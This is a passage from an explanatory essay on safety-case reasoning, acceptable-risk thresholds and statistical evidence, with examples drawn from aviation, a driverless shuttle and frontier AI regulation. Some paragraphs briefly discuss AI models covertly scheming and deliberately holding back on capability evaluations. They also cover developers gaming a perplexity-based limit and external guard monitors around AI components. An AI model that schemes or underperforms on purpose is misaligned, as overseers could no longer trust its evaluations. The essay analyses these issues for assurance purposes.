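However, the deductive approach does not resolve the disagreement. Rushby regards Toulmin's influence on safety cases as unfortunate because Toulmin was concerned with fields such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may not agree on the premises. Yet a claim containing the word "acceptably" brings the same kind of disagreement into engineering. Two reviewers could agree that the shuttle's argument is valid and that the injury rate is below the limit, and still disagree about the side-claim. Toulmin's rebuttals are useful here because they prompt developers to list the circumstances in which their reading of "safe" would be wrong, such as a route that passes a school. Developers can record these circumstances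 as defeaters in Assurance 2.0.

The computer scientist Cliff Jones, whom Bloomfield and Rushby quote, noticed the same limit in software. A proof can show at most that a program satisfies its formal specification. Whether the specification does anything useful is, in Jones's words, "not susceptible to mathematical argument". Similarly, the shuttle's developers can give reasons for their side-claim about the injury rate, but someone with the authority to accept the risk has to agree.

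## Who decides what "acceptably" safe means?

In the shuttle example, someone has to agree that any rate below one injury per million km is acceptable. Whoever writes that side-claim has chosen which harm to count (injuries, but not damaged cars) and how much of it to allow. They may also have chosen a comparison, such as the injury rate of the bus that the shuttle replaces. Regulators in older industries have made these choices in several ways, some of which leave more to the system's builders.

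### Aviation: a number derived from an aim

The limit of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour, comes from the aim that nobody should expect one in the entire life of all aeroplanes of a type. A failure is catastrophic if it "would prevent continued safe flight and landing". Bloomfield and Rushby show how the aim leads to the number. The aeroplanes of a modern type make between 10⁸ and 10⁹ flights altogether, and an average flight lasts about 90 minutes:

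10⁸ flights × 1.5 hours = 1.5 × 10⁸ hours

10⁹ flights × 1.5 hours = 1.5 × 10⁹ hours

To keep the expected number of catastrophic failures below one, the rate has to be under about 7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for the smaller fleet and 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the larger. The usual figure of 10⁻⁹ is a round number between the two. If failures occur independently at exactly that rate, the smaller fleet has about a 14% chance of at least one catastrophe in its lifetime, and the larger fleet about 78%. The usual figure is therefore slightly too high to meet the aim for the most heavily flown types.

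European guidance on the rule, AMC 25.1309, derives the same figure differently. Historically, aeroplanes had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which allows 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. They then assumed, "arbitrarily" in the guidance's word, that an aeroplane has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of 10⁻⁹. On this reading, the limit applies to each condition separately. An aeroplane with a hundred conditions, all at the limit, would suffer a catastrophic failure every ten million hours, and the larger fleet would suffer about 150. Anyone who cites 10⁻⁹ in a safety claim therefore has to specify whether it covers one failure condition or all of them.

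A derivation is valuable because outsiders can follow it. A passenger with no engineering training can understand the aim and object to it, for example because a limit for each aircraft type allows more total crashes as types are added. Engineers can separately dispute the number of flights or the assumption about a hundred conditions.

### Tolerability bands

Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), looks at the risk to a person rather than the failure rate of a machine. Its report *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides a person's yearly risk of death from an activity into three bands.

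| Band | Yearly risk of death | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public | The activity stops or the risk comes down, except in exceptional circumstances |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The operator reduces the risk as far as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | The operator keeps the risk there, usually without further measures |

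The injury rate per kilometre is not enough to determine which band a risk falls in. Suppose one in ten of the shuttle's injuries is fatal and the risk falls evenly on 2,000 people who use the street. If one shuttle drives 36,500 km a year and causes injuries at the limit of one per million km, each person's yearly risk of death is about 1 in 550,000, near the bottom of the tolerable band. With fifty shuttles on the same street, the risk rises to about 1 in 11,000, just inside the limit for the public.

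Even in the tolerable band, the shuttle is acceptable only if the operator has reduced its risk as far as reasonably practicable. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal interpreted this to mean that an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose a better sensor would halve the single shuttle's risk for ten years, preventing about 0.018 deaths. That is worth about £36,500 if the operator values preventing a death at £2 million, roughly what the UK government uses for road schemes. If the sensor costs £20,000, the operator clearly has to buy it. At £50,000, the cost exceeds the benefit, but probably not grossly, so the operator should still buy it. At £500,000, the operator could reasonably refuse. HSE has never set an exact point at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

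No single number can express this duty, because it depends on which improvements are available and what they cost. If the shuttle's developers use "acceptably safe" in HSE's sense, they need a side-claim that no reasonably practicable improvement remains. That side-claim could become false when a supplier halves the price of a sensor, even though the shuttle drives as before.

### Comparison with human drivers

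In the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, Parliament required the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim for a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers", and must also aim to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without automated vehicles.

The choice of driver can determine whether a vehicle meets the standard. The Law Commissions, whose review led to the Act, asked in 2020 whether an automated vehicle should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Suppose human drivers on the shuttle's route injure 1.2 people per million km on average. If careful drivers cover 90% of the distance but cause 60% of the injuries, their rate is 0.8. A shuttle with a rate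 of 1.0 would be safer than the average driver but would fail the Act's standard.

However, crash records do not label drivers as careful, so an analyst who wants the lower figure has to decide which crashes to remove. Few people would count a drunk driver as careful, but a driver who glanced at the radio for a second is harder to classify. The analyst also has to subtract the distance that the excluded drivers covered without crashing. Setting the standard by comparison with human drivers therefore still requires much of the judgement involved in choosing a number, because someone has to choose the baseline. The comparison also leaves open whether fewer deaths overall could make up for more deaths among children or cyclists.

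The Department for Transport began work on the principles with a call for evidence in June 2025. Under the Act, ministers must consult bodies that represent the industry, road users and the cause of road safety, and lay the statement before Parliament. Manufacturers can argue for a looser reading of "careful and competent", but they cannot adopt one in their own safety cases.

### Harm thresholds for frontier AI

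Frontier AI has no comparable record of accidents and no obvious human equivalent. Lawmakers have instead defined how large a harm must be to concern them. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident of a kind the act lists, such as the model giving expert help with a biological weapon.

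Summaries of the law often slightly misstate the figure. Brookings, a think tank, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) both describe it as fifty deaths. The statute also counts serious injuries, so an incident that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would qualify. A developer who copied "fifty deaths" into a safety case would be making a weaker claim than one who used the statute's wording.

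The number changed while the bill was in progress. When the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed an earlier draft, the threshold was more than 100 people. When it analysed a later version, the threshold had fallen to more than 50, while the $1 billion figure had stayed the same. The later version also replaced damage to "rights in money or property" with damage to, or loss of, property. This change may exclude some purely financial losses.

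New York's RAISE Act had a threshold of 100 people when the governor first signed it in December 2025. An amendment, which AI Law Wiki records as signed on 27 March 2026, replaced this with California's figures, and the text published by the New York State Senate now refers to the death or serious injury of "more than fifty people". The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Unlike in aviation, critics have no derivation to examine, because neither state's definition gives a reason for choosing fifty.

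The definitions also set no limit on how likely such an incident may be, describing the risk only as "foreseeable and material". By contrast, HSE proposed in 2001 that a single accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 per year. The American statutes specify a similar size of harm but leave the frequency to developers, who, as the law firm Davis Polk explains, must publish their own approach to setting thresholds for catastrophic risk.

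The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, also lets them decide how much risk is acceptable. For each systemic risk, a developer who signs the Code must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one the model has not reached, or justify other criteria if tiers do not suit the risk. The developer must also allow a safety margin and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. Reviewers can then compare test results with the developer's criteria, but two developers could define very different tiers and both follow the Code.

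In its 2025 safety case on scheming (a model's covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend), Google DeepMind leaves it to society to decide how much harm counts as "severe". This is reasonable, because a company has no mandate to decide how many deaths the public should regard as severe. But the company cannot avoid the question entirely, because its choice of tests implies a threshold. A model probably needs less skill to delete one firm's records than to disable a national power grid, so its failure on a given test may rule out the larger harm but not the smaller one.

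A developer in this position could provisionally adopt the statutory figure and claim that the model cannot cause the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in one incident. Reviewers would then know what the case covers, but the figure would still be a poor definition of "acceptably safe". Lawmakers wrote it to identify the risks that developers have to plan for, and a model likely to kill 40 people would fall below it.

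### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a limit on the capability of AI models, which would apply before anyone had estimated the harm they might do. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, had suggested the measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, so developers should track how well it predicts. Perplexity measures this on text that the model has not seen:

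perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th token before seeing it. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better predictors have lower perplexity. The expression inside exp( ) is the model's loss, so a limit on perplexity is equivalent to a limit on loss.

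Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people, and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where this limit should be, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to a developer that broke it. Like Google DeepMind, they leave the central judgement to society, which they say must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

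Four days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on loss. Loss describes a model only after pretraining, when it learns to predict text, and misses the later stage of reinforcement learning, when it learns to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic sees two problems with such a limit. Developers would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and in the meantime they could find better ways to train models.

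OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Any limit on loss that permitted GPT-4o would also have permitted o3. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Scores from different developers are also hard to compare, because they divide text into tokens differently.

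Other researchers supported the proposal despite its faults. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that developers could game a limit on perplexity. In their deliberately silly example, a model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might struggle to decide whether an unusual training objective was an evasion or a genuine improvement. And if developers kept discovering better training methods while the limit was in place, they could advance very quickly once it was relaxed. Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would gain time and could improve with use. They consider it harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because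 it relies on a concrete measurement.

They are probably right that an incomplete limit is better than none, as long as nobody treats it as a definition of safety. In Assurance 2.0, replacing "people can still control this model" with "this model's loss is above the limit" would be a concretion step, and its side-claim would be that people can control any model above the limit. That side-claim is very hard to support because models with the same loss can differ greatly in what they can do, as GPT-4o and o3 show. Even a perfect measure of capability would not determine where to set the limit.

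### Should developers or public bodies set the threshold?

Developers know the most about their models and can revise a threshold within days of a surprising test result. This matters because, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports, rapid change in the field has prevented a stable scientific consensus. A legislature that wrote a technical limit into law in 2025 might have chosen a benchmark that every new model now passes.

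Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adds an argument from competition in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice, attracts staff and customers because of it, and so leads its rivals to copy it. Anthropic has taken some steps of this kind that slow its own work. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

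But the companies that make this case do not want to rely on it alone. Amodei also calls for legislation on risk assessment, auditing and the pace of development. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and argues that without shared rules, cautious developers will fall behind. A company that sets itself a strict threshold is immediately at a disadvantage, while much of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers.

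In standard risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning and later compares the results of its analysis with them. But a developer that sets its own threshold can also change it after seeing the results. Suppose the threshold is a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a catastrophic incident, and the developer's analysts estimate the chance at 1 in 500. The developer could add safeguards, delay the release or raise the threshold to 1 in 400. It could not raise the threshold if someone else controlled it.

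Public bodies have a better claim than developers to decide how much risk is acceptable, because they answer to the people who bear it. They can also apply one standard to every developer. Their record on frontier AI is less reassuring. California and New York both chose a threshold of fifty people, but neither state's definition includes a derivation of that figure or a tolerable frequency. Public bodies may be able to act faster than developers suggest, since New York's amendment took eleven weeks from introduction to signature, though it mostly adopted figures that California had already chosen.

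Frontier AI could divide this work between regulators and developers, much as older industries do. Aviation regulators set the aim, and engineers design to a rate derived from it. HSE sets the outer limits and leaves operators to work out which precautions are reasonable, subject to the courts. For frontier AI, a public body would decide which harms count and how likely they may be. Developers would then work out which model capabilities would push the risk above that level, and justify the resulting technical limits to outside reviewers. A limit on perplexity could be one of those limits, alongside others that cover reinforcement learning.

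American law has so far defined only how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic. Brookings explains that under SB 53, each large developer writes and publishes its own plan for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Nobody outside the company has to agree that the remaining risk is acceptable before the company releases a model.

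## How is a precise claim tied to something measured?

Developers have to show that their system meets the limit set for it, but they can rarely measure this directly. The driverless shuttle's limit was one injury per million km, and a single shuttle would take decades to drive that far. Before approval, its developers can measure only narrower things, such as how quickly the controller applies the brakes or which lines of code ran during testing. In Assurance 2.0, developers connect these measurements to the claim about injuries with substitution steps.

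### How substitution works

Bloomfield and Rushby define substitution as showing that property A of model P ensures property B of model Q. A "model" here is any description of the system from some point of view, such as its timing or behaviour. A list of requirements, a simulation and the program code are all models. Usually either the property or the model stays the same.

Suppose the shuttle stops within 7 m in a simulation, and the developers conclude that the real shuttle will too. They are applying the same property to a different model, so they have to show that the simulation matches the shuttle in everything that affects stopping distance, such as weight and tyre grip. When both models are sets of requirements, engineers can trace each requirement in one to its counterpart in the other, or prove mathematically that the two sets correspond.

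In other steps the model stays the same and the property changes. The developers might argue that the shuttle stops within 7 m of the point where it detects an obstacle because its controller applies full braking within 0.2 seconds. Elementary mechanics provides the link:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

At 25 km/h, or 6.9 m/s, with a deceleration of 5 m/s², the shuttle travels 1.4 m while reacting and 4.8 m while braking, for a stopping distance of 6.2 m. This step needs side-claims that the shuttle never exceeds 25 km/h and that its brakes always achieve 5 m/s² on this road. If wet leaves cut the deceleration to 3 m/s², the stopping distance rises to 9.4 m. The formula is still correct, but the side-claim about braking is false, so the conclusion no longer follows.

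In substitution, as in concretion, the side-claim and the lower claim must together imply the upper one. But substitution depends on how one property affects another, which is a question of fact or mathematics, while concretion depends on how people interpret a word.

The lower claim has to imply the upper claim, but the reverse need not hold. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes substitution as replacing a claim with one that is "logically equivalent or more useful", but the step doesn't require equivalence. If the lower claim turns out to be false, the upper claim loses its support but may still be true. For example, a controller that took 0.3 seconds would fail the claim about reaction time, but the shuttle would still stop in 6.9 m.

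### From the top of a case to the bottom

A typical Assurance 2.0 case starts with concretion, continues with substitutions through increasingly detailed models of the design, and ends with evidence. The table shows one branch of the shuttle's case.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The shuttle is acceptably safe | Concretion, to a limit on injuries |
| The shuttle injures people less than once per million km in the stated conditions | Decomposition into hazards, one of which is a person stepping into the road |
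| The shuttle stops within 7 m of the point where it detects a person | Substitution, using mechanics |
| The controller applies full braking within 0.2 seconds | Substitution, from the behaviour of the code to the behaviour of the controller |
| The code meets its timing requirement | Substitution, using a theory of testing |
| The timing tests ran on the final code, and all of them passed | Evidence incorporation |

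Developers can choose how far each substitution reaches. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires both high-level and low-level requirements for software at the three most critical levels, A to C. For the less critical Level D, it requires only high-level requirements, so the argument must go from the code to those requirements in a single step. Bloomfield and Rushby expect people to have less confidence in that step and its side-claims to be harder to justify.

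This seems to conflict with their rule for combining confidence, since each extra step may add side-claims, each of which adds some doubt. They therefore let analysts adjust the calculated figure for the strength of the justification. That is sensible, but it means analysts cannot use the calculation to decide how many steps a case should have.

### What the evidence is and what it means

The developers normally first use evidence to support a measured claim, which describes what the evidence is. They then use a substitution to move from that claim to a useful claim, which describes what the evidence means for the system. In Bloomfield and Rushby's main example, the measured claim is that requirements-based tests achieved MC/DC coverage, and the useful claim is that there is no unreachable code.

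Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) measures how thoroughly tests exercise the choices in a program. Each choice is called a decision, and the true-or-false parts that make it up are its conditions. To achieve MC/DC, the tests must use every entry and exit point in the program, make every decision and condition come out both true and false, and show that each condition can change the outcome of its decision by itself.

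Suppose the shuttle opens its doors if it is stationary and is either at a stop or has had its emergency button pressed. The three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough for this decision:

| Test | Stationary | At a stop | Emergency button | Doors open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

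Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the shuttle is stationary, so together they show that this condition matters. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for being at a stop, and tests 3 and 4 for the emergency button.

"Requirements-based" means that the testers write each test from what the software should do, without looking at the code. A tool then records which parts of the code the tests exercised. The measured claim needs side-claims about where the results came from: that the testers used the version that will run on the shuttle, that the recording tool and the method for judging each result are trustworthy, and that the testers followed a sound procedure. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest packaging this information with the results, perhaps under a cryptographic checksum, to keep the package intact.

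A theory of coverage connects the coverage record to the useful claim that the program contains no unreachable code. Unreachable code is code that no input can cause to run. No test can run it, so it would appear as a gap in the record, and a complete record therefore means there is none. This holds only if the tool covered everything in the final program, including anything the compiler added. The testers must also not have excluded awkward sections from the count or altered the program to force its conditions to be true.

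A simpler measure would support this claim, because code cannot be unreachable if a test has run it. Requirements-based tests are more valuable for a stronger claim that Bloomfield and Rushby also mention, that the code contains no unintended functions. For example, a programmer might have left in a feature that opens the doors on the move if someone holds down the bell for ten seconds. That code is reachable, so the claim about unreachable code could still be true. But no requirement mentions the feature, so tests based on the requirements would probably miss it and leave a gap in coverage to investigate. If a tester closed the gap by writing a test from the code, coverage would be complete but the dangerous feature would remain. The stronger claim therefore needs a side-claim that every test came from a genuine requirement.

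Separating measured claims from useful ones can also expose a misreading of the data. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force asked its Statistical Research Group where to add armour to aeroplanes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage, 1.55 in the fuel system and 1.11 in the engines. The holes were a measure of damage, but the Air Force wanted to know about survival. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that it would be a mistake to armour the fuselage because it had the most holes, since the figures came only from planes that had survived. The correct measured claim was that the fuselage could take the most damage without bringing the plane down. The engines needed the armour, because planes hit heavily there had not come back.

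Even when the two claims match, the evidence may be weak. One test of its strength is to ask how likely the same evidence would be if the useful claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend several measures of this kind, including one that the statistician I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing:

weight of evidence = log [P(evidence given claim) / P(evidence given not claim)]

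Suppose the tests have a 90% chance of achieving full coverage if there is no unreachable code. If there is unreachable code, the tool would report full coverage only if it malfunctioned, which has perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The ratio inside the brackets is then 900, so someone who started with even odds should be about 99.9% confident in the claim after the tool reports full coverage.

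### Why the theory belongs outside the argument

The theory behind the claim about unreachable code takes a few sentences to explain. Other theories need far more space, as in Holloway's example of a father deciding whether Tim is a safe driver. Defending the choice of four points about Tim, including his licence and clean record, would require statistics on young drivers and an account of what makes them crash. Holloway puts some of this material in the argument, and Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the full detail would overwhelm the argument.

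The father can find some gaps by comparing documents. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) gives examples. A person who praises Tim's driving might mention a minor accident that is missing from the official record. Tim's licence might come from a different state from the one where the game is. The case also contains nothing about the condition of his car. But comparing documents would not tell the father whether a young man with all four traits is a safe driver.

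That question is much the same for every young driver, so Bloomfield and Rushby leave it to a theory written by specialists. In the father's argument, a substitution step links a set of observable traits to "safe driver", with the theory as its justification. The specialists might choose the same four traits as Holloway, but the father would no longer have to defend the choice. His side-claims would be that the theory applies to Tim and that it is credible, given who wrote it, who reviewed it and where people have used it.

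The father should check most carefully whether the theory applies. Young drivers tend to crash more often when they carry teenage passengers. If the specialists mainly studied young men driving alone in daylight, their theory would not cover a trip home in the dark with Jon in the passenger seat, even if Tim has every trait on the list. The car and the route raise separate questions that need their own theories or evidence.

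Bloomfield and Rushby hope that widely used theories will become in effect "pre-certified", so that reviewers have to check only how each case applies them. This would save much work and stop developers from improvising an explanation for every case. But a mistake in a popular theory would affect every case that relied on it, and reviewers would have less reason to look for the mistake. Safety cases should therefore link to their theories, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, so that reviewers can examine the theories when something looks wrong.

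### When verified software misses the aim

If nobody wrote a requirement to keep the shuttle's doors closed on the side facing traffic, the program may contain no code to do it. The tests could still achieve full coverage, and a mathematical proof could show that the program meets its specification. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave a precise account of this problem in the 1990s.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, distinguishes the machine that engineers build from its environment, the relevant part of the world around it. A requirement is a condition on the environment. A specification gives programmers enough information to build the machine without knowing anything further about the environment. Facts about the world connect the two:

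(facts about the world AND specification) implies requirement

*A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) teaches a version of this to software students as the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula". The formula has the same form as a substitution step, with the facts about the world as the side-claim. According to Zave, the framework makes it possible to determine exactly when requirements work is complete.

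A zoo with a coin-operated turnstile wants nobody to get in without paying, but the machine cannot detect people getting in. It can detect only coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. The specification therefore covers only these events: the barrier stays locked until a coin arrives, lets one person through, then locks again. This achieves the zoo's aim only if people have to push the barrier to get in and cannot push it while it is locked. A child who crawls underneath gets in free even though the machine is working as specified.

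Zave and Jackson's formula reduces how much is left to judgement, but Cliff Jones's remark that mathematics cannot show whether a specification does anything useful still applies. If engineers write down the requirement and the facts formally, they can prove that a machine built to the specification would satisfy the requirement, provided the facts are true. They cannot prove the facts themselves, such as that children never crawl under turnstiles, or that the zoo was right to want payment from everyone.

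Software that followed its specification contributed to an airliner accident in Warsaw on 14 September 1993. Pilots need spoilers and reverse thrust to slow an aircraft on the runway, but using them in flight can be disastrous, so the Airbus A320's software allowed them only after landing. The software could not detect a landing directly, so it relied on the weight on both main landing gear legs or, for the spoilers, on how fast the wheels were turning. A Lufthansa A320 landed in heavy rain with a tailwind, one main leg touched down well before the other, and the wheels slid on standing water. According to Kelly's approximate figures in *Fundamental Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, the aircraft travelled 950 m in 12 seconds without braking and was still moving at 70 knots at the end of the 2,800 m runway. Two people died. The designers had assumed that an aircraft on the ground would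 quickly press down on both legs or spin its wheels, and that assumption failed in the Warsaw landing.

Developers can build this distinction into the structure of a case. Murugesan and colleagues describe one for ArduCopter, an open-source drone autopilot, with arguments that the specified behaviour is what people need (intent), that the software behaves as specified (correctness), and that anything extra in the software does no harm (innocuity). Proofs help with correctness, and coverage helps to find extra functions. But the Warsaw designers' mistake was a failure of intent, so someone had to question the facts about the runway to catch it.

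### When no accepted theory exists

Many tests of AI models have no accepted theory linking their results to broader claims. Suppose a model fails 18 of 20 hacking tasks. The developer can easily support a claim about that score, but wants to claim that the model cannot break into a power company's network. A theory linking the two claims would have to establish that the tasks require the same skills as a real attack, that the model performed as well as it could, and that it won't have better tools or more attempts once it is in use.

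Without such a theory, nobody can say how strongly the test result supports the claim. Suppose a model without the ability would do this badly 95% of the time. A capable model might also do this badly, because the testers gave it poor instructions or because it held back. If the chance of that is 30%, the ratio in Good's formula is only about 3, and someone who started with even odds should be about 76% confident that the model lacks the ability. The 30% is also a guess that is hard to check. Engineers can test a coverage tool on programs with known gaps, but evaluators seldom have a model that they know to be both capable and holding back. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* likewise found that the safety case's test results gave only weak support to claims about deployment.

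Accepted theories exist for some claims about AI. If evaluators draw 3,000 requests at random from a model's ordinary use and find no harmful answers, they can use standard statistics to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful answers is below about 1 in 1,000. This conclusion depends on the side-claims that future requests will resemble the sample and that the evaluators can recognise a harmful answer. The first side-claim is false when an attacker searches for a request that produces a harmful answer.

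A developer who has no theory linking test results to a broader claim can limit the claim to what the tests measured, or state the link as an unsupported side-claim so that whoever approves the system can see what they are taking on trust. Either option is better than presenting a test score as if its meaning were obvious, but neither establishes that the system is safe.

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that developers of machine-learned components can fill the gap. Engineers who write conventional software can explain why it works, because they designed it to work that way. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that a machine-learned component is opaque and that its developers arrive at it by experiment. There may be no series of design models for substitution steps to follow. For example, a self-driving car uses machine learning to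 build its picture of the road. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that nobody can assure that this picture is accurate.

*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) recommends treating AI components as untrusted black boxes and checking them from outside while the system runs. For example, a self-driving shuttle could have a separate radar and a simple conventional program that brakes for any solid object ahead, though it would probably also brake for harmless objects such as cardboard boxes. Its developers would then have to show that the radar detects people in time and that the program applies the brakes, instead of showing that the neural network recognises every pedestrian. Established theories of sensors and software could support both claims.

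A guard that has to tell a person from a box may also need machine learning, which Bloomfield and Rushby accept as long as the guard differs enough from the main system. Suppose the main system's network and the guard each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. If half of the network's misses happen in low sun that also blinds the guard, both miss at least one pedestrian in 2,000. The case therefore needs a side-claim that the two fail independently, and the developers need evidence for it.

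Guards are much harder to build for general-purpose models. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that correct answers are hard to specify or check across such a wide range of tasks. They still call aligning opaque models intractable and want developers to focus on the surrounding system. Their advice is convincing for the shuttle, where the guard has a simple physical job. For a chatbot, the guard would often be another language model, and the guard's developers would need a theory of what its test results mean.

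## What can an assessor do with a precise claim?

Developers must take a series of concretion and substitution steps to connect "the shuttle is acceptably safe" to something engineers can measure, and they have to defend a side-claim at almost every step. The assessor then has a claim that evidence can contradict, and can calculate how much evidence is needed to support it.

### Refuting the claim

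The precise claim is that the shuttle, in stated conditions and during its first 12 months, injures a person in a collision less than once per million km. One shuttle drives 36,500 km in that year. If its true rate were exactly at the limit, and injuries occurred independently, it would have a 3.6% chance of injuring anyone during the year and about a 1 in 1,500 chance of doing so twice or more. A single injury would therefore cast serious doubt on the claim, and a second would refute it for practical purposes. The assessor and the developers can agree on how to interpret one or two injuries before the shuttle carries any passengers.

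They could not do the same for "acceptably safe". Nobody said beforehand which injuries would change the verdict, so no particular number of them clearly counts against the claim. After two injuries, the developers might point out that both were bruises, or that the bus the shuttle replaced used to injure people too, and these could be fair points.

Developers can build such checks into the safety case. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators for this. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) describes an indicator as a comparison between a measurement and a threshold, attached to one claim in the case. If the comparison is false, the claim "has been falsified". An indicator can stay true for years before it becomes false, so operators have to keep checking it after approval.

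Indicators attached to claims lower in the case can give a warning before anyone is hurt. A single 8 m stop refutes the claim that the shuttle stops within 7 m of the point where it detects a person. The injury rate might still be below the limit, but the assessor knows which part of the argument has failed.

### Calculating the length of a test

If injuries occur independently at a constant rate r, the chance of driving d km without one is exp(−r × d). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit, the developers need a test so long that a shuttle at the limit would have only a 5% chance of completing it without an injury:

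d = −ln(0.05) / r = 3.0 / (1 per million km) = 3.0 million km

If the shuttle injured one person during the test, the distance needed would rise to 4.7 million km.

Developers can do similar calculations for systems that act only when called on, such as the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor, by counting demands instead of km. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022) reports that IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, recommends this kind of statistical testing. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a system that handles 4,602 demands without failing. Its assessors can be 99% confident that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands.

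The best-known calculation of this type concerns self-driving cars. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that researchers at RAND, an American research institute, worked out how far the cars would have to drive to demonstrate a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for American drivers. The table compares their answer with those for the other cases.

| Claim | Confidence | Failure-free testing needed | Time |
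|---|---|---|---|
| Less than one injury per million km | 95% | 3.0 million km | 82 years for one shuttle, or 20 months for fifty |
| Less than one injury per million km | 99% | 4.6 million km | 126 years for one shuttle, or 2.5 years for fifty |
| Fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 95% | 275 million miles | 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph |
| Less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours | 95% | 3 billion hours | About 340,000 years for one aircraft |

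Even with fifty shuttles, the developers would need 20 months to test a claim that covers only 12 months. A large commercial fleet of self-driving cars can drive 275 million miles, but only after someone has allowed it onto the road. A billion failure-free hours, or about 115,000 years, would give only 63% confidence that the aviation limit is met, and 95% confidence would take three times as long.

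These figures also depend on the assumptions that the tests represent real use and that the testers notice every failure. Bishop and colleagues point out that assessors are never certain of such assumptions, so their real confidence should be somewhat lower.

### Adding confidence from before the test

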